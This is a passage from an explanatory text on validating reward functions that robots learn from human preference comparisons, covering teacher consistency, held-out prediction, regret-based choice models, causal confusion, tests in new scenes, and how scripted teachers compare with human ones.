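The teacher therefore agrees with themselves 82% of the time. Even a perfect reward would predict only 90% of this teacher's new answers, because the other 10% are mistakes. To work backwards from an agreement rate a to the teacher's accuracy p, a designer can use

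p = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

Agreement of 68%, for example, implies an accuracy of 80%.

This estimate is usually too high. A teacher who remembers the earlier answer, or misjudges the cup's tilt the same way both times, will agree more often than the formula assumes. The estimate is also too high when some pairs are harder than others. For example, if a teacher is certain about half the pairs and guesses on the rest, they are right 75% of the time and agree with themselves 75% of the time, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%.

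A short test also gives only a rough estimate of the agreement rate. If the true rate is 82%, the answers to 20 repeated pairs will usually match on 13 to 19 of them. On a live arm with nine-second handovers, just watching those repeats takes six minutes.

If the teacher contradicts themselves on a third of the repeated queries, the queries are the most likely cause. The options may be too similar, or the camera angle may hide how they differ. Choosing clearer pairs or adding an "about equal" button may help, and the software should meanwhile use a lower rationality coefficient. If the contradictions come mainly near the end, the session is probably too long.

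### Predicting unseen comparisons

The designer can hold back some of the teacher's answers and count how many the reward predicts. The result only makes sense next to the teacher's own accuracy. If the reward picks the better option with probability r, and its mistakes are unrelated to the teacher's, the share of answers it predicts is

rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)

If the teacher is right 90% of the time, a score of 82% means that the reward is right about 90% of the time, and a score of 66% means that it is right only 70% of the time.

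If the learned reward fits the answers it was trained on but predicts the held-back answers poorly, the robot probably needs more answers or more varied queries. If the reward fits neither set and the teacher was consistent, it probably can't express the teacher's preference, so the designer should look for a missing feature or try a more flexible form than a weighted sum.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, point out that such scores are indirect and depend on which comparisons are in the test. Log-likelihood is even harder to interpret. Wilde and colleagues used it to compare sliders with choices, but consider it more suitable for comparing methods than for judging one reward. However, the basic check applies to rewards from any source. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well the preferences implied by a reward function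 match a person's own.

### When people don't add up the reward

Predictions can also fail because people don't add up the reward within each clip, as the usual choice model assumes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the shortfall of a segment σ is

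shortfall(σ) = V(start) − [reward during σ + V(end)]

V is the total reward the robot would collect from a given state if it acted as well as possible. The probability of each choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the negative of the shortfall in place of the reward. The paper's name for the shortfall is "regret", but this regret describes a single clip, whereas the regret defined earlier describes a learned reward.

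Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a cup ten steps away, and the teacher compares two clips, each two steps long.

| | Moves towards the cup | Moves away from the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| V at the start | −10 | −10 |
| V at the end | −8 | −12 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 4 |

The usual model predicts a 50/50 choice because both clips have the same total. The shortfall model predicts a 98% chance that the teacher will pick the clip in which the robot moves towards the cup.

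Knox and colleagues tested this with a simulated delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, first learned the reward as sums of money: the van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. They then compared pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

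These answers depended on both the reward within the clip and how much the van's prospects had improved. Compared with the usual model, the shortfall model predicted the answers better and learned rewards that led to better driving. With only the first batch of answers, the usual model had produced driving worse than random moves, so the researchers collected a second batch solely to improve its results.

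The usual model has a further problem when a task ends as soon as the robot succeeds, because a reward can predict every comparison correctly and still produce a robot that never finishes. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted answers stay the same. But if the robot in the cup example learns a reward of +1 per step instead of −1, it will avoid the cup to keep collecting reward.

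With predictable movements, the two models agree if both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, so showing complete handovers from the same starting position avoids much of the problem. Otherwise, the designer can use a choice model that looks ahead, although it requires an estimate of V and assumes that the teacher can recognise good behaviour. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best routes hard to work out, and their model still did better. But their participants were judging routes through a grid world with a reward they had just been taught, so the advantage might differ for a robot arm near someone's face.

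### Optimising the reward and watching the robot

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show most clearly that good predictions are not enough to validate a learned reward. They trained neural-network rewards for three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on someone's arm. For each task, a scripted teacher answered 52,326 comparisons without mistakes. They then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

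| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward's score for the robot trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the robot trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

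The last two rows show that the learned rewards were at fault, because they gave higher scores to the robots that did worse. When a designer sees bad behaviour, scoring a recording of good behaviour with the same learned reward helps locate the problem. If the recording scores higher than the bad behaviour, the reward may be fine and the training or planning has failed, so more answers from the teacher won't help.

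Spurious features caused many of the errors in the learned reward. In almost all the feeding trajectories, the spoon stayed in front of the person's face, so moving it further back also brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned roughly "further back is better" instead of "closer is better". Both rules score a spoon 5 cm in front of the mouth higher than one 20 cm in front, so ordinary comparisons rarely distinguish them. But the wrong rule scores a spoon 15 cm behind the mouth even higher, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

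In the reaching task, fast joint movement coincided with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small bonus. The trained robot then folded its arm and spun much faster than in any trajectory the teacher had compared. At that speed, the bonus outweighed the benefit of reaching the target. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion.

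Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also used. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward worked well, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward network's inputs no longer included information about the food.

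In a preliminary test, asking about the robot's latest behaviour did not expose such errors, although it should. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy and had a scripted teacher compare them with one another and with the older ones. The learned reward still predicted comparisons well, and the robots still performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues, however, had successfully taught several simulated robots with queries from ongoing practice, so the test doesn't rule out the approach. Tien and colleagues also found less trouble with a simulated running robot, whose true reward depended mostly on forward speed. With the largest set of comparisons, its learned reward ranked the better runner higher.

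A designer who finds this kind of failure should revisit the features and the variety of behaviours. It may help to remove features that the teacher knows are irrelevant, to show the bad behaviour beside a good one in a new query, or to ask the teacher for reasons.

A designer can find some errors in a learned reward before the robot acts on it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) uses saliency maps, which show how strongly each input affects the reward, and counterfactual inputs, which change part of a scene to test whether the reward changes. A designer can also plot the reward over recordings of a success and a failure. Luu and colleagues did this for the banana-lifting task on a real Sawyer arm. A reward trained on only the five human answers gave sensible values to the success but also high values to part of the failure. The reward trained with Luu and colleagues' additional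 labels clearly separated the two recordings.

### Testing new situations

A robot that behaves well in one scene may still have learned the wrong reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora illustrate this with a simulated vehicle whose reward penalises long paths and jerky turns. Both features have a true weight of 0.5, and the vehicle plans routes to two destinations using two different estimates of these weights.

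| | Estimate A, w = (0.4, 0.6) | Estimate B, w = (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Regret, destination 1 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Regret, destination 2 | 0.17 | 0 |

The estimates have the same alignment, but A produces the better route to destination 1 and B the better route to destination 2. The measures disagree because a planner turns the weights into behaviour, and similar changes in the weights can affect the route very differently. Many different weights may lead to the same tight path around one side of an obstacle, but once the weight on path length is high enough, a small further increase can send the vehicle around the other side.

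Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that regret can be arbitrarily large even when alignment is very close to 1. But with a fixed bank of trajectories, if both weight vectors have length one, regret can't exceed the distance between them multiplied by the largest distance between any two trajectories' features. For example, an alignment of 0.98 puts the vectors 0.2 apart, so if no two handovers in the bank are more than 4 apart in feature space, regret is at most 0.8. High alignment is therefore more reassuring when the features have sensible units and limited ranges.

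To find out how often the measures disagree, they drew sets of 100 random weight vectors for vehicle navigation, simulated driving, and a robot arm serving drinks. They treated each vector in turn as a possible estimate of a user's true weights. The average correlation between alignment and the reward collected was only 0.41 to 0.45 across the three tasks. The reward collected in one scene predicted the reward in other scenes weakly for navigation (0.44) and driving (0.48), but much better for serving drinks (0.80).

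These figures may exaggerate the problem for a robot that has finished learning, because most random estimates are much worse than learned ones. The earlier maximum-regret study used learned driving rewards, and there errors in the training scene did predict errors in new scenes well. Results carry over better for some tasks than others, so a designer can't rely on one scene.

New situations for the cup handover could include a laptop on the other side of the table, a taller person, or a different starting position for the arm. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing test scenes where the reward is likely to fail rather than choosing them at random. If the robot hands over the cup well in the original scene but carries it over the laptop in another, the scenes used in the queries are the first thing to check. The selection rule may also be at fault if the queries ended after one good route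 was found.

A robot that keeps learning at home needs further checks whenever its reward changes. Repeating every physical test would be expensive and possibly dangerous. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) suggests comparing the retrained reward directly with an earlier version that is known to work, to check that the reward hasn't changed too much.

### What scripted teachers leave out

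In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note that most robotics research on preference-based reinforcement learning still uses a known reward function in place of people, because human answers are expensive. Such a teacher never makes mistakes, which can be a drawback. Suppose a risky shortcut gains 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe route gains 0. The shortcut is better on average, but if the possible gain were 9, the safe route would be better. Knox and colleagues show that a flawless teacher who judges only outcomes would rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so the robot couldn't tell which route to take. A teacher who makes fewer mistakes when two outcomes differ more in reward would reveal something about the size of that difference.

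*B-Pref*, a 2021 benchmark by Kimin Lee and others, was an early attempt to make scripted teachers more realistic. Tien and colleagues used its approach to simulate teachers that made more mistakes when rewards were close, gave less weight to the beginning of a clip, skipped pairs in which both options were poor, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. For two of these teachers, the learned rewards predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as those learned from a perfect teacher, but the robots performed far worse. Even these scripted teachers, unlike people, don't get tired, miss a difference because of the camera angle, or change their minds after watching more handovers.

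Luu and colleagues recently made a comparison using human answers about seven sets of recorded behaviour from simulated robots. Four people without a robotics background gave the answers for the four manipulation tasks, and those for walking and hopping came from an existing collection. Each reward started from ten labelled pairs, which the software used to label thousands more. The table also shows the results with every reward set to zero, which left the robots to do little more than imitate the recordings.

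| | Scripted answers | Human answers | All rewards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, recordings half from an expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Walking, recordings from a learner's practice | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Hopping, recordings half from an expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
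| Sweeping an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The averages are only a rough guide because they mix benchmark scores for walking and hopping with success rates for the other tasks. They suggest that people are nearly as good as scripted teachers, but the walking tasks account for the whole gap. On one walking task, human answers led to a lower score than having no reward.

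One possible reason is that a single mistake matters a lot when there are only ten answers. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong, and the software may copy that mistake to many other pairs. Another possible reason is that people wanted something different from what the benchmark measures. The benchmark rewards moving forward efficiently, while a person might also care whether the walk looks natural. In that case, a lower score wouldn't mean that the robot had learned the person's preference badly. Scripted answers can also work less well than human ones. For another set of hopping recordings, Luu and colleagues used human answers in their main experiments because scripted ones were ineffective even in large numbers.

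### Small groups and assigned preferences

Many of the studies with people and physical robots had 10 to 15 participants. A study that small can reveal a large, consistent benefit but can't measure precisely how large it is. If 9 of 12 people prefer one method, the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%.

Who takes part also matters. The students who taught the JACO arm could reach for a cup themselves, so they may have been less bothered by an awkward handover than someone who depends on the robot every day. They may also have found it easier to rank three movements on a screen. Recruiting online gives access to more people, but Knox and colleagues filtered out those who misunderstood the task or didn't pay attention, so their results don't describe some of the owners a home robot would have to learn from.

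Assigning a preference, as in the CRED study, lets researchers calculate regret, but a robot at home has to learn personal preferences. A study could cover both by having each person teach an assigned preference and then their own. A week later, participants could answer some of the original queries about their own preference again and compare new handovers on the real arm. If their answers were less consistent across the two sessions than within the first, that would suggest their preferences had changed, and the robot would need a way to update its reward.
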